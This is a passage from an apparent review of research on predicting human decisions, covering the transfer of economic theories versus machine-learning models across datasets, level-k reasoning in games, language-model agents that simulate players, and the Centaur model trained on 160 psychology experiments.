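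Plonsky and colleagues also trained BEAST-GB on some experimental contexts and tested it on others. They report that it generalised robustly and beat direct empirical generalisation, which uses the behaviour observed in one context as the forecast for another. That forecast is harder to beat than it may seem, because if 65% of people chose an option in one experiment, 65% is a sensible forecast for the same choice elsewhere. But the observed figure contains chance variation, especially if few people took part, and a model can reduce this variation by drawing on many related problems. Context may still affect choices, even though the regularities BEAST-GB had learned predicted behaviour in the new context better than the results from the old one did.

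### From numbers to words

In all these tests, people chose between gambles with numerical payoffs and, usually, stated odds. Outside the laboratory, people are more likely to read that an investment is "steady" or that a route is "usually quicker". In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) tested whether data from numerical gambles help to predict choices between gambles described in words.

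Each of the 1,000 problems began as a pair of numerical gambles, which a language model rewrote without stating payoffs or probabilities. In one pair, option A paid a sure 1, and option B paid 5 with probability 0.23 and otherwise 2, so B always paid more than A. But participants who saw the text read that A was appealingly consistent and couldn't offer any surprisingly high rewards, while B had an advantage for risk-takers who wanted the excitement of a larger gain. Based on this description, someone who dislikes risk could sensibly choose A. An average of 31 online participants answered each problem, once and without feedback.

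Marantz and Plonsky further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 900 of the problems. On the other 100, its error was 1.21. When they also trained it on human choices from the part of choices13k without feedback or hidden odds, the error fell to 1.10. When they instead added 20,000 numerical problems with answers from BEAST, the error was 1.23, slightly above the original 1.21.

A difference of 0.11 is small for a test with 100 problems, but there wasn't much room for improvement. Chance variation among 31 people gives even a perfect model an expected error of about 0.81 on a problem that splits the population evenly, and 0.52 on one that splits it 80–20. So the numerical data may have removed a substantial part of the avoidable error.

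The approach behind BEAST-GB predicted choices poorly when the options were described in words. Marantz and Plonsky had a language model read each pair of descriptions and judge, for example, which option had the better worst case. They then trained a machine-learning method on these judgments. Its error was 3.95, the highest in their main comparison. On numerical problems from choices13k, by contrast, BEAST-GB had a lower error than GPT-4o (0.94 versus 1.04). A theory about payoffs and probabilities is hard to apply when people have to infer both from a sentence, and the language model's inferences may not match theirs.

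Marantz and Plonsky suggest that the numerical data helped because people's choices in the two formats have something in common. But the benefit is weak evidence of transfer, because the model had also trained on 900 problems in words, and they didn't report how well a model trained only on numerical gambles would do. The people in choices13k were also online participants, like those who read the descriptions, whereas BEAST's designers had fitted it to students in a laboratory. So the human data might have helped by giving the model information about how inconsistently online participants choose, rather than about how people weigh risks.

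## Economic models and black boxes compared across groups of participants

Few researchers have data on thousands of gambles. More often, an economist estimates a model from one group's answers to a few dozen gambles and uses it to predict another group's answers. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, ask whether an economic theory or a black box predicts the second group's answers better.

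They call each dataset a domain. Each domain has its own participants and may also have its own gambles or its own way of presenting them. Moving a model from one domain to another can therefore mean new people, new items or both.

### Three ways to score a transfer

Suppose a researcher fits model m to a training domain S, which gives the prediction rule $f^m_S$, and then tests the rule on a target domain T. Its average error there is $e(f^m_S, T)$. Andrews and colleagues use three measures:

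$$\text{transfer error} = e(f^m_S, T)$$

$$\text{transfer shortfall} = \frac{e(f^m_S, T)}{\min_k e(f^k_T, T)}$$

$$\text{transfer deterioration} = \frac{e(f^m_S, T)}{e(f^m_T, T)}$$

Transfer shortfall, which earlier drafts called normalized transfer error, is a model's transfer error divided by the lowest error that any model in the comparison achieves after refitting to the target domain. Transfer deterioration is a model's transfer error divided by its own error after refitting.

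In this example, a researcher fits three models to participants in Lyon and tests them on participants in Toronto. The third model values every gamble at its average payout. The errors are invented and are in dollars.

| Model | Fitted in Lyon, tested in Toronto | Refitted in Toronto | Shortfall | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 6 | 5 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| Random forest | 9 | 4 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 9/4 = 2.25 |
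| Average payout | 10 | 10 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 10/10 = 1 |

The random forest predicts the Toronto data best when it is trained on data from there, but prospect theory predicts it better when both models are fitted to data from Lyon. Deterioration measures how much refitting a model to new data would improve its predictions, not how accurate they are. The average-payout rule therefore has a perfect deterioration score, because it has no parameters to refit, even though its predictions are the worst of the three.

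Transfer error is hard to compare across domains because it depends on the stakes and on how much people disagree. A model will usually miss by more dollars when the prizes are $1,000 than when they are $10. Transfer shortfall allows for this by dividing the model's error by the error achievable with models refitted to the same domain. These denominators are slightly too low because the refitted models are scored on the same answers used to fit them, so a ratio a little above 1 needn't mean that a transfer failed.

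### From 44 datasets to a forecast for the next one

A single transfer, such as from Lyon to Toronto, may be unusually easy or hard. Andrews and colleagues therefore collected 44 domains, trained each model on each domain in turn, and tested it on each of the others, which gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 transfers per model. They took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as a forecast interval, a range that should contain the result of a future transfer with a stated probability.

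The probability comes from a counting argument. Suppose a researcher trains a model for a new, 45th domain on one of the original 44, picked at random. The 45 domains allow 45 × 44 = 1,980 possible transfers, and if nothing distinguishes the new domain in advance, the researcher's transfer is equally likely to be any of them. Andrews and colleagues have already measured about 95.6% of the 1,980, and at least 90% of those they measured fall between the two percentiles. The interval therefore contains the new result with a probability of at least 0.956 × 0.9, or 86%.

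The argument requires the domains to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their labels would not change the analyst's expectations. Exchangeable domains can differ greatly, as long as the analyst can't tell beforehand which one will be unusual. The assumption fails if the 44 domains are laboratory experiments with small prizes and the 45th is a set of families insuring their homes. It can also fail if researchers run experiments in places where they expect large effects, because effects may be smaller in the next place. The 86% applies to a training domain picked at random, so analysts can't rely on it if they know that their own training data are unusual.

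### The ranking reverses

The 44 domains come from 14 papers. Thirty of the domains are samples from different countries in one international study. In every domain, participants gave certainty equivalents for gambles with two possible prizes. The domains range in size from 72 to 8,906 answers.

Andrews and colleagues compared two economic theories with two general-purpose algorithms. Their version of expected utility theory has one parameter, for risk aversion. Their main version of prospect theory has four: an exponent for gains, an exponent for losses, and two parameters for the probability weighting curve. It has no loss-aversion coefficient λ.

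A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts gambles into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize exceeds $20, and predicts the average answer in each group. Kernel regression predicts the value of a gamble from the answers to other gambles, giving more weight to more similar ones.

All four models receive only the two prizes and the probability, so each one predicts the same answer for everyone in a domain who sees the same gamble. Their errors can't fall to zero, because people disagree about what a gamble is worth.

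Andrews and colleagues first tested the models within each domain. They divided the domain's answers into ten parts, fitted each model to nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test part. Both black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 domains, though not by much. The table compares these results with the 5th to 95th percentiles across the 1,892 transfers.

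| Model | Error within a domain (random forest = 1) | Transfer error | Transfer shortfall | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | $2.56–16.41 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | $2.46–15.99 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
| Random forest | 1 | $2.71–31.39 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |
| Kernel regression | About 1 | $2.75–33.62 | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 |

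The lower ends of the ranges are almost identical, and every model sometimes transfers nearly perfectly. At the upper ends, which describe bad transfers, prospect theory's error is 2.62 times the best achievable error, while the random forest's is 6.42 times. The forest's range is the same for shortfall and deterioration, which suggests that it was usually the best-fitting model once Andrews and colleagues refitted it to the target domain.

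Prospect theory and expected utility theory show a similar reversal. Prospect theory predicts better within a domain, but the range of its shortfall has a higher upper end. Its extra parameters help it describe one group's answers, but they can also be fitted to features of that group's gambles that the next group's gambles don't share.

These intervals reflect the worst transfers more than the typical ones. In about 35% of the transfers, the random forest had a lower error than prospect theory, and in many others the two were close. But the forest was rarely much better and sometimes far worse, with an error up to 32.8 times as large. Someone who tried both models on a single new group might see no difference and wrongly conclude that they transfer equally well.

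The 30 countries complicate the forecast because they come from the same study, which makes it hard to regard them as separate draws. Transfers between two of these countries make up 870 of the 1,892, or 46%. Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the 14 papers as one domain. The guaranteed probability for the intervals fell to 78%, but the black boxes still transferred worse.

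Andrews and colleagues also relaxed exchangeability. If the next domain will resemble some of the 44 more than others, an analyst can give more weight to transfers into the ones it resembles. Under every possible weighting, including those most favourable to the random forest, prospect theory's shortfall was still lower than the random forest's at every percentile from about the 87th upwards. For transfer error in dollars, this held only from about the 95th. However, if the new domain is unlike all 44, no weighting of the existing results will represent it.

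### New people or new gambles

An obvious explanation for the reversal is that black boxes overfit, learning quirks of one group that don't apply to another. Andrews and colleagues give the example of people who value gambles according to the digits they contain. A random forest could learn this habit, but prospect theory has no parameter for it. The forest would predict better than prospect theory within that group and worse elsewhere.

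The international study provided a test of this explanation. Participants in 29 of the countries valued the same 28 gambles, and those in the remaining country valued 24 of them, so moving a model between countries changed the people but barely changed the gambles. If the black boxes had learned the quirks of a particular group of participants, they should have transferred poorly here too. But the intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across the models. The two ratios differed slightly between models, with shortfall no higher than roughly 1.25 for any of them.

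Andrews and colleagues then did the reverse, treating each of the 24 gambles that all the countries shared as a domain containing the answers from every country. The gamble changed from one domain to the next, while the population stayed the same. The theories transferred much better than the black boxes, and the gap was even larger than in the main analysis.

This second test is very hard for a random forest, because a forest trained on one gamble can only predict that gamble's average answer for every other gamble. The theories also won under more reasonable conditions, when Andrews and colleagues trained the models on three or five gambles. In the one-gamble test, the theory with the lowest upper end was a version of prospect theory with γ as its only free parameter. One gamble provides too little information to estimate four parameters.

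An example from the paper shows why the two kinds of transfer are so different. One group says that a gamble with an even chance of paying $10 or nothing is worth $3. Expected utility theory can fit this exactly, and so can a decision tree that always predicts $3. If a second group values the same gamble at $4, both models are wrong by $1. A third group is given a different gamble, which pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11. The tree still predicts $3, although the gamble pays at least $10. Expected utility theory, with risk aversion fitted to the first group, predicts a little under $11.

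Such failures are likely because of how the algorithms work. A random forest averages answers from its training data, so it can never predict a value above the highest answer it has seen. Kernel regression with the settings in the study measures the similarity of two gambles as $e^{-d^2/3}$, where d is the distance between them. If prizes enter in dollars, a gamble whose larger prize is $5 away from its nearest training example has a similarity of about 0.0002 to it, so the predicted value is close to zero. By contrast, when all the prizes are gains, both theories imply that multiplying the prizes by 100 multiplies the certainty equivalent by 100. Someone who values a coin toss for $10 at $4 should value one for $1,000 at $400. People may be more cautious with $1,000 at stake, but $400 is still a much better guess than $4.

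Part of the theories' advantage may therefore come from this proportional rule rather than from anything specific to expected utility or prospect theory. A random forest that predicted the certainty equivalent as a share of the larger prize would have much of this rule built in. Andrews and colleagues leave combinations of theory and machine learning to future work.

Flexibility alone is a poor explanation for the gap, because prospect theory is flexible too. Liang, who also co-wrote the transfer study, describes a way to measure how much a theory rules out. Researchers generate random patterns of answers and see how closely the theory can fit them. A score of 0 means it can fit any pattern, and a score of 1 means it fits no better than a simple baseline. Prospect theory scores only 0.28 on gambles with two prizes, so its close fit to such data within a domain is weak evidence that it has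 the right structure. Its success with new gambles is more informative. Gambles with more prizes would test the theory more strictly, because it rules out more for them.

### How much depends on the training gambles

If black boxes fail because the gambles are new, it should be possible to predict when they will fail without looking at anyone's answers. Andrews and colleagues tried to predict the ratio of the random forest's transfer error to prospect theory's from features of the gambles in each domain, such as the average, spread and range of the prizes and probabilities.

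Guessing the same ratio for every transfer gave a mean squared error of 2.57. Predicting the ratio from features of the training gambles reduced the error to 0.98, while using features of the target gambles reduced it only to 2.52. Using both sets of features reduced it to 0.76. The forest's relative performance therefore depended heavily on which gambles it was trained on.

The best single predictor of the ratio was whether the larger prize varied in the training domain. In three domains, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities changed. The predicted ratio was 5.47 for the 129 transfers from these domains and 1.43 for the other 1,763.

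This affects how to read the headline comparison of 2.62 with 6.42. The 129 transfers are 6.8% of the total, so they could largely determine the random forest's 95th percentile. For a researcher whose training gambles cover a wide range of prizes, the forest is less risky than the figure of 6.42 suggests. The ratio of 1.43 still favours prospect theory, but by a much smaller margin. Training on three domains at once also narrowed the gap, mostly by making the forest's results less variable.

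More varied data may also explain why black boxes did so well on choices13k. A network trained on thousands of different gambles seldom has to extrapolate far to predict another one from the same collection. BEAST-GB, which combines machine learning with a theory, also remained accurate in new experimental contexts. The poor results here come from two standard algorithms, usually trained on a few dozen gambles or fewer, so they don't show that every machine-learning model transfers badly.

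The international study also doesn't show that differences between people are unimportant. The models' errors include variation among people within each country, which can hide mistakes about the average. Suppose individual answers vary around a country's average with a standard deviation of $4. A model that gets every average right has an error of $4, while one that misses every average by $2 has an error of √(16 + 4), or about $4.47, so its shortfall is only 1.12. But the $2 might matter a great deal to a modeller who wants to predict the average amount people in Toronto will pay.

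The 30 samples also came from one study with nearly identical gambles. Networks performed much worse when Thomas and colleagues transferred them between laboratory students and online workers.

### Still one kind of task

In all 44 domains, people put a price on a gamble with two prizes. The inputs are always the same three numbers and the output is always an amount of money, so nobody has to decide what counts as a prize or a reference point. The study therefore tests transfer to new people and new items, but not to new tasks. Prospect theory's good results here are compatible with the finding that its parameter values changed when other researchers fitted it to lotteries and then to a card game.

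There is little evidence from other settings. Liang cites a 2019 study of conditional cash transfers, which are payments to families that meet requirements such as sending their children to school. In that study, economic models gave better policy recommendations in new contexts than black boxes did. Liang writes that more empirical work is needed to establish how widely the result holds. In finance, *Teaching Economics to the Machines* (2026) reports that a network pretrained on data simulated from a theory priced options better than the theory itself or purely data-driven models. However, option prices come from markets rather than from one person's decisions.

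The method doesn't depend on gambles. An analyst could treat each task as a domain, or could measure, instead of prediction error, whether an estimate such as a loss-aversion coefficient above 1 reappears in the next domain. But they would need data from many tasks, some reason to regard the next task as exchangeable with the earlier ones, and models that can take all the tasks as input.

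## Predicting how people play games they have not seen before

When Ana prices a gamble, the outcome depends only on chance. In a game, what she earns also depends on what another player does, so a model of her play has to cover both how she chooses and what she expects the other player to do. Either part of the model could fail to carry over to a new game.

The simplest way to test such predictions is with a two-player matrix game, in which both players choose at the same time and a table lists what each earns from every combination of choices. Researchers often study first-time play without feedback, so that people have to reason about the game instead of learning from experience. The traditional prediction is that players will choose a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player could earn more by changing only their own choice, but people often play something else.

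### Level-k reasoning and noisy best response

Level-k models assume that players reason through a limited number of steps instead of playing an equilibrium. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent, and most researchers assume they pick at random. A level-1 player makes the best choice against a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player makes the best choice against a level-1 opponent, and so on.

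Suppose Ana chooses A or B while Ben chooses C or D, for these points:

| | Ben picks C | Ben picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Ana picks A | Ana 40, Ben 10 | Ana 10, Ben 30 |
| Ana picks B | Ana 20, Ben 15 | Ana 20, Ben 20 |

If Ana is a level-1 player, she treats Ben as a coin flip. A then averages 25 points and B gives 20, so she picks A. If she is a level-2 player, she first works out what a level-1 Ben would do. He averages 12.5 points from C and 25 from D, so he picks D, and Ana does better with B. (B and D are also the Nash equilibrium.)

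Real players make mistakes, so researchers usually apply the softmax rule to the payoffs a player expects, given what the player believes about the opponent. They call this noisy best response or quantal response, and write the softmax parameter as η instead of the β used for gambles. At η = 0.2 per point, a level-1 Ana picks A 73% of the time. A level-2 Ana who thinks Ben is a level-1 player with the same η expects him to pick D 92% of the time, so she picks B 82% of the time.

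But she may think Ben is more erratic than she is. If she believes his η is 0.02, she expects him to play D only 56% of the time. A is then worth about 23 points to her, and she picks it 65% of the time. Her choices now look like those of a somewhat noisy level-1 player, although she has reasoned two steps ahead. It is therefore hard to infer from someone's choices how deeply they reason unless we know what they believe about the other player.

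### A neural network and 2,416 games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected a large dataset of human choices in matrix games, comparable to choices13k for gambles. They randomly generated 1,208 payoff tables, with payoffs from 1 to 50 points. The two players in a table face different problems, so there were 2,416 problems in all. They had 4,673 American online participants make 93,460 decisions. Every participant played 20 different games, each against a new opponent, and saw no results until the end.

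The researchers trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each option from the payoff table alone. They then scored each theory by its completeness, which measures how much of the network's improvement over random guessing the theory achieves:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of random guessing} - \text{error of the theory}}{\text{error of random guessing} - \text{error of the network}}$$

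All the scores come from games left out of the fitting.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion, the same in every game | 82% |
| Level 2 with risk aversion and noise that varies with the game | 96% |
| The same, with depth of reasoning also varying with the game | 97% |
| Neural network | 100% |

A simple behavioural theory with fixed parameters thus accounts for most of the pattern in people's choices, and far more of it than equilibrium does. To find out what the theory was missing, Zhu and colleagues kept the level-k formula but used small neural networks, with the payoff table as input, to set some of the formula's parameters. In the 96% model, these networks set two quantities for each game: the player's own η and the η that the player attributes to the opponent. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well added only one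 percentage point. These games therefore differ mainly in how reliably people find the best response, and the number of steps people reason matters much less.

That doesn't establish that people reason exactly two steps. The fitted η averaged 9.28 for players' own choices but only 1.09 for the choices they seemed to expect from opponents. A level-2 player who expects such erratic choices from an opponent can be hard to tell from a level-1 player, as when Ana thought Ben was erratic.

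A network that outputs η for each game is still partly a black box, so the researchers looked for features of the payoff table that predicted η. They combined the useful ones into an index of complexity. The index depends on how many steps of reasoning a player needs to reach the equilibrium, how awkward the trade-off between the options is, whether the equilibrium gives good payoffs, how large and varied the payoffs are, and how unequally they are split between the two players. Unlike reported uncertainty, the index is available for a new game before anyone has played it.

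Zhu and colleagues tested the index in a preregistered experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, who also said how sure they were of each choice. Participants took longer over games with higher complexity scores on the index (a correlation of 0.23 across games) and felt less certain of their choices in them (0.24). Their choices also responded less to differences in expected payoff in the more complex games, the same attenuation that Enke and his colleagues found in many other decisions.

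These correlations are small. Squaring them suggests that the index accounts for only 5% or 6% of the variation between games in thinking time and doubt, although noise in the game averages makes the true figures somewhat higher. The new games came from the same generator as the earlier ones, and the new participants came from the same website under the same entry rules, so the experiment tested new people and new games within one task. Zhu and colleagues caution that outside the laboratory people often can't put numbers on the outcomes and may be unsure what the other side wants or can do.

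### Does a person keep the same level?

All of this describes the average player. If a person's level were a lasting trait, a modeller could estimate Ana's level in one game and use it to predict her play in the next. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested this in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* by having the same people play two families of games.

The first family is undercutting games. In one, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. Picking 4 wins $10 from anyone who picked 5, 6 or 7. Among the lower numbers, a player wins $10 by picking exactly one less than the opponent. Against a random opponent, 4 is the best choice, so a level-1 player picks 4, a level-2 player picks 3 and a level-3 player picks 2. Players at higher levels pick 1, which is the equilibrium.

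The second family is guessing games. Each player has a range of allowed guesses and a target, and earns more the closer their guess is to the target times the opponent's guess. Suppose Ana can guess from 100 to 500 with a target of 0.7, and Ben from 300 to 900 with a target of 1.3. A level-1 Ana expects Ben to guess 600 on average, so she guesses 0.7 × 600 = 420. A level-2 Ana expects a level-1 Ben to guess 1.3 × 300 = 390, so she guesses 0.7 × 390 = 273.

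The participants were 116 students at Ohio State University, who played four undercutting games and six guessing games without feedback. The 2014 working paper gives these figures for how often a person's level was the same in two places:

| Comparison | Same level | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| One undercutting game and another | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| One guessing game and another | 34.7% | 31.1% |
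| All undercutting games and all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

Students' levels carried over fairly well from one undercutting game to another, barely from one guessing game to another, and not at all between the two families of games. The ranking of students by level didn't carry over between the families either. When all students were compared in pairs, the same student had the higher level in both families in 22.7% of pairs, and the order reversed in 25.0%. The remaining pairs tied in at least one family. Tests of intelligence, memory and reading other people's emotions generally didn't predict students' levels.

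Even the 57.6% should be read with some caution, because each level corresponds to the same number in three of the four undercutting games. A student who repeated a favourite number would have looked consistent across those three.

In the guessing games, by contrast, noise may hide consistency. Only about 14% of guesses exactly matched what any level above 0 would choose. Georganas and colleagues had to assign the rest to the level that fitted best, and they note that this procedure puts too many people in level 1 even if they guess at random. When they applied the same analysis to an earlier guessing-game experiment, levels agreed 41.9% of the time. Participants in that experiment had received longer instructions and had to pass a test on finding the best response. Georganas and colleagues suggest that this preparation prompted more people to use level-k reasoning. If so, level-k reasoning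 is one of several methods that a game may or may not bring to mind.

### Changing levels between nearly identical games

*Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models* (Cooper, Fatas and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that doesn't require researchers to assign a level to each choice. An earlier version describes an experiment in which 224 people played five classes of games, each made up of four closely related games.

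One class of games was the traveller's dilemma. Both players claim an amount from 110 to 200, and each receives the lower of the two claims. Whoever claimed less also gets a bonus, and whoever claimed more pays a penalty. The size of the bonus and penalty, either 20 or 80, can differ between the two players. A level-1 player expects the opponent to claim at random, so only the player's own bonus affects their choice. A level-2 player wants to claim just below a level-1 opponent, whose claim depends on the opponent's bonus. So if the researchers change one bonus at a time, a level-1 player should react only to changes in their own bonus, and a level-2 player only to changes in the opponent's.

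In each of the three classes that allowed this test, only about a fifth of participants reacted like a consistent level-1 player, and almost none reacted like a consistent level-2 player. Only one of the 224 participants did either in all three classes.

Such a strict test counts every mistake as inconsistency, and assigning levels game by game has the same weakness. If everyone had a fixed level and researchers identified it correctly 90% of the time, 41% of people would still appear to change level at least once across five classes of games. Cooper and colleagues therefore fitted models that allow for noisy choices. They estimated that 89% of participants changed level, about half of them from one game to the next and the rest only between classes. Participants rarely made plainly bad choices, even in the last games of the session, which suggests that the changes weren't just confusion.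 They also tended to reason more deeply when doing so paid more, and those who did well on a reasoning test used higher levels more often.

Yet when the researchers fitted their model to four classes of games, it predicted average choices in the fifth well. A model that wrongly assumed each person's level was fixed also predicted them reasonably well. Forecasting the average only requires a similar share of people at each level in the new game, even if they are different people. But these shares aren't always so stable. In Georganas and colleagues' guessing games, the share of players classed as level 1 ranged from 37% to 71%.

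People's levels may also change from game to game because their beliefs about their opponents change. Someone who can reason four steps ahead should still play like a level-1 player against an opponent who picks at random. *Measuring higher-order rationality with belief control* describes an experiment that removed uncertainty about the opponent by pairing people with computer players and telling them that the computers were fully rational. People reasoned more deeply against the computers than against other people, and their levels were relatively stable across games. People may therefore have a fairly stable limit on how far they can reason, but their play against a human opponent also depends on how well they think that opponent reasons.

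Cooper and colleagues argue that changing beliefs can't easily explain their results. That is plausible for games that differ only in the size of a bonus, because Ana has little reason to revise her opinion of other players between them. Both explanations may be right, since changing beliefs may account for some changes between very different games while a looser choice of method accounts for changes between similar ones. Either way, Ana's level against one opponent is a poor basis for predicting her choice against another.

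People may be more consistent in how generously they treat others. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Humans display a "cooperative phenotype" that is domain general and temporally stable*, had online participants play several games in which they could pay to benefit someone else. Those who cooperated more in one game also tended to do so in the others, and this tendency lasted over time but didn't extend to paying to punish people who behave badly. In a harder test, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, measured each person's dislike of unequal payoffs in some games and used it to predict their choices in others. The predictions were good for the group but much worse for individuals. The two results are compatible because people can keep their ranking while the amounts change, as they did with insurance.

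### Language models that play as level-k reasoners

To apply a level-k model to a new game, a researcher must turn the rules into payoffs and decide what a level-0 player would do. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) have a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, do this work. They describe the game in words, give the model written instructions to reason like a particular type of person, and record its choice. They use the choices of a set of these simulated players, or agents, to predict how a human population will choose.

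Some instruction will always fit the data, but it may not carry over to another game. Suppose people given $20 to share with a stranger offer between $6 and $9. An instruction to offer a random amount in that range would match them perfectly, but it makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. An instruction to be self-interested but fair might work in both cases. Testing the two instructions on held-out people who also shared $20 wouldn't distinguish them, because both predict those people well. Manning and Horton therefore restrict the instructions to ones drawn from a theory, choose the mixture that best fits one game, and check it on a different game before using it to predict a third.

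The researchers' first game was the 11–20 money request game. Each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for one less than the other player. The obvious request is 20. A player who expects the other to request 20 requests 19, a player who expects 19 requests 18, and each further step of reasoning lowers the request by one. The agents' instructions described different degrees of strategic reasoning, and the researchers adjusted the mix of agents to match fewer than 200 human choices. They then tested the mix on variants of the game that other people had played.

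The comparison agents were based on historical figures, Myers-Briggs personality types, or instructions to pick particular numbers. They sometimes matched the human choices in one variant but failed in others.

Manning and Horton next ran four new games with ranges of 1–10 or 1–7. The theory-based agents' prediction error was 53% to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without special instructions. In some of these games, the agents predicted the new participants' choices better than the most relevant published human data did. Human data reflect the particular game that produced them, so this suggests that the agents had captured more than the original distribution of numbers.

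The larger test used games that differed much more. The researchers varied the range of choices, the bonus and the way the money was divided, among other things, and every combination of these gave 883,320 games. Some games reward cooperation, while in others one player's gain is the other's loss. Many have an option that is best whatever the opponent does. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. They had built the agents months before they created these games.

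In the average game, the agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the instructions. At that ratio, a choice the plain model gave 10% would get about 15% from the agents. The agents gave people's choices 1.38 times as much probability as a Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy model, which is similar to level-k but assumes players expect opponents from all the levels below their own.

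This is a strong test of transfer because the 1,500 games were sampled at random. They represent the other 881,820, so the confidence intervals apply to the whole list, though not to games outside it, such as bargaining over several rounds. Andrews and colleagues, by contrast, had to assume that the next group of participants would resemble the ones they had studied.

The ratios also show only that the agents beat three alternatives, not how close they came to the best possible prediction, which is what the completeness measure estimates for matrix games. With about three people per game, the data are enough to measure average performance across games but not to tell whether the agents predicted the spread of choices in any particular game. The language model both reads the rules and applies the theory, so when a prediction fails, it is hard to tell which step went wrong.

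### Options that stand out

In some games, a level-k player has no reason to prefer one option over another. Suppose Ana and Ben each win $10 if they name the same meeting place in New York, and nothing otherwise. Every match pays the same, so every place is equally good against an opponent who chooses at random. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people solve such problems by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them. Many of the people he asked chose Grand Central Station.

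In *The nature of salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked two groups to do things like name a year or a flower. One group could give any answer they liked, while the other tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner. The second group's answers matched far more often, which required more than repeating whatever first came to mind. Someone free to name any year might choose the year of their birth, but the current year is more likely to match a stranger's answer. What people pick for themselves is therefore an imperfect guide to what they pick when they need to coordinate.

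A modeller could build salience into level 0 by assuming that unthinking players favour whatever stands out. This has worked within one type of game, hide-and-seek, in which one player picks a labelled hiding place and the other tries to find it. Georganas and colleagues report that a level-k model fits these games well, but that the fit seems to depend on assuming that level-0 players favour the places that stand out.

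A level-0 player by definition ignores what the opponent is trying to do, so if the labels stay the same, the rule for which ones stand out should be the same whether people want to match or to avoid each other. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) tested this in *How portable is level-0 behavior?* As Cooper and colleagues summarise the result, level-0 behaviour responded to the strategic features of the games when it should not have. A modeller who estimates the rule from a hiding game therefore can't assume that it will predict where the same people would try to meet.

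## Centaur, one language model trained on 160 experiments

Manning and Horton described a theory to a language model and had it apply the theory to new games. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) left out the theory and trained a language model directly on the choices people made in many different experiments. They started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and called the trained model Centaur. The final version of their paper, *Centaur*, appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

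Most of the models discussed so far need a researcher to translate each new task into prizes, probabilities or payoffs. Centaur takes the task's instructions as input, so it can predict behavior in any experiment that someone can write down. Researchers disagree about what those predictions are based on.

### From an experiment to a text

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The experiments include gambles, slot-machine games, memory tests, category learning and planning problems. Psych-101 includes data from choices13k, the 2018 Choice Prediction Competition, and the balloon task and card game from the Basel–Berlin study.

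For each experiment, the researchers wrote a program that turns a participant's whole session into one text. In one experiment, people learn a hidden rule that sorts shapes into categories R and C. The text begins with the instructions and then describes each step in order. The participant sees a small white triangle and presses R, the correct category is R, a big white square comes next, and so on. Markers enclose each key press.

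A language model normally learns to predict every next word fragment in a text. In training Centaur, Binz and colleagues counted only its errors on the enclosed responses. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, write the probability that this training tries to increase as

$$P(\text{next choice} \mid \text{instructions, stimuli, feedback, earlier choices})$$

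The stimuli are what the person has seen so far, including the current screen.

Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, meaning they trained it further on new data, but they kept its original weights fixed and trained only a small addition to them. Where the original model multiplies by a matrix W, the fine-tuned model multiplies by W + BA (leaving out a scaling factor). B has only eight columns and A only eight rows. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 131,000. The training took about five days on one graphics processor.

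Centaur has no parameters specific to Ana, such as a loss-aversion coefficient. It predicts her choices only from the text of her session, so if she has taken the sure amount ten times, it can predict that she will take it again. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) points out that Psych-101 doesn't link the same person's choices in different tasks. Centaur's training therefore never required it to predict a person's behaviour in one task from their behaviour in another.

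### New participants, new stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on held-out participants in experiments it had trained on. On choices13k, Centaur's published negative log-likelihood is 0.43, compared with 0.53 for untuned Llama, 0.66 for a specialised psychological model and 0.69 for random guessing. Centaur therefore typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 65%, compared with about 59% for Llama and 52% for the specialised model.

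Oh and Gobet put the published scores from 34 experiments on a common scale, where 0% is random guessing and 100% is perfect prediction. Centaur averages 47% and the specialised models 30%. But the specialised model predicted better in a group of slot-machine experiments known as the horizon task, with a published score of 0.36 against Centaur's 0.40 (lower is better).

Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on tasks that differed from its training data. One was a two-stage decision problem with a new cover story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another was a slot-machine game with three options instead of two. The last was a set of logical reasoning problems, a domain missing from Psych-101. They report that Centaur generalised to all three.

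Some of these changes are more demanding than others. A new cover story changes the wording but not the choices or their consequences, so a model can succeed by matching it to the old task. Adding a third slot machine changes the structure slightly. Only the reasoning problems require predictions about a different kind of task.

### The shortcut objection

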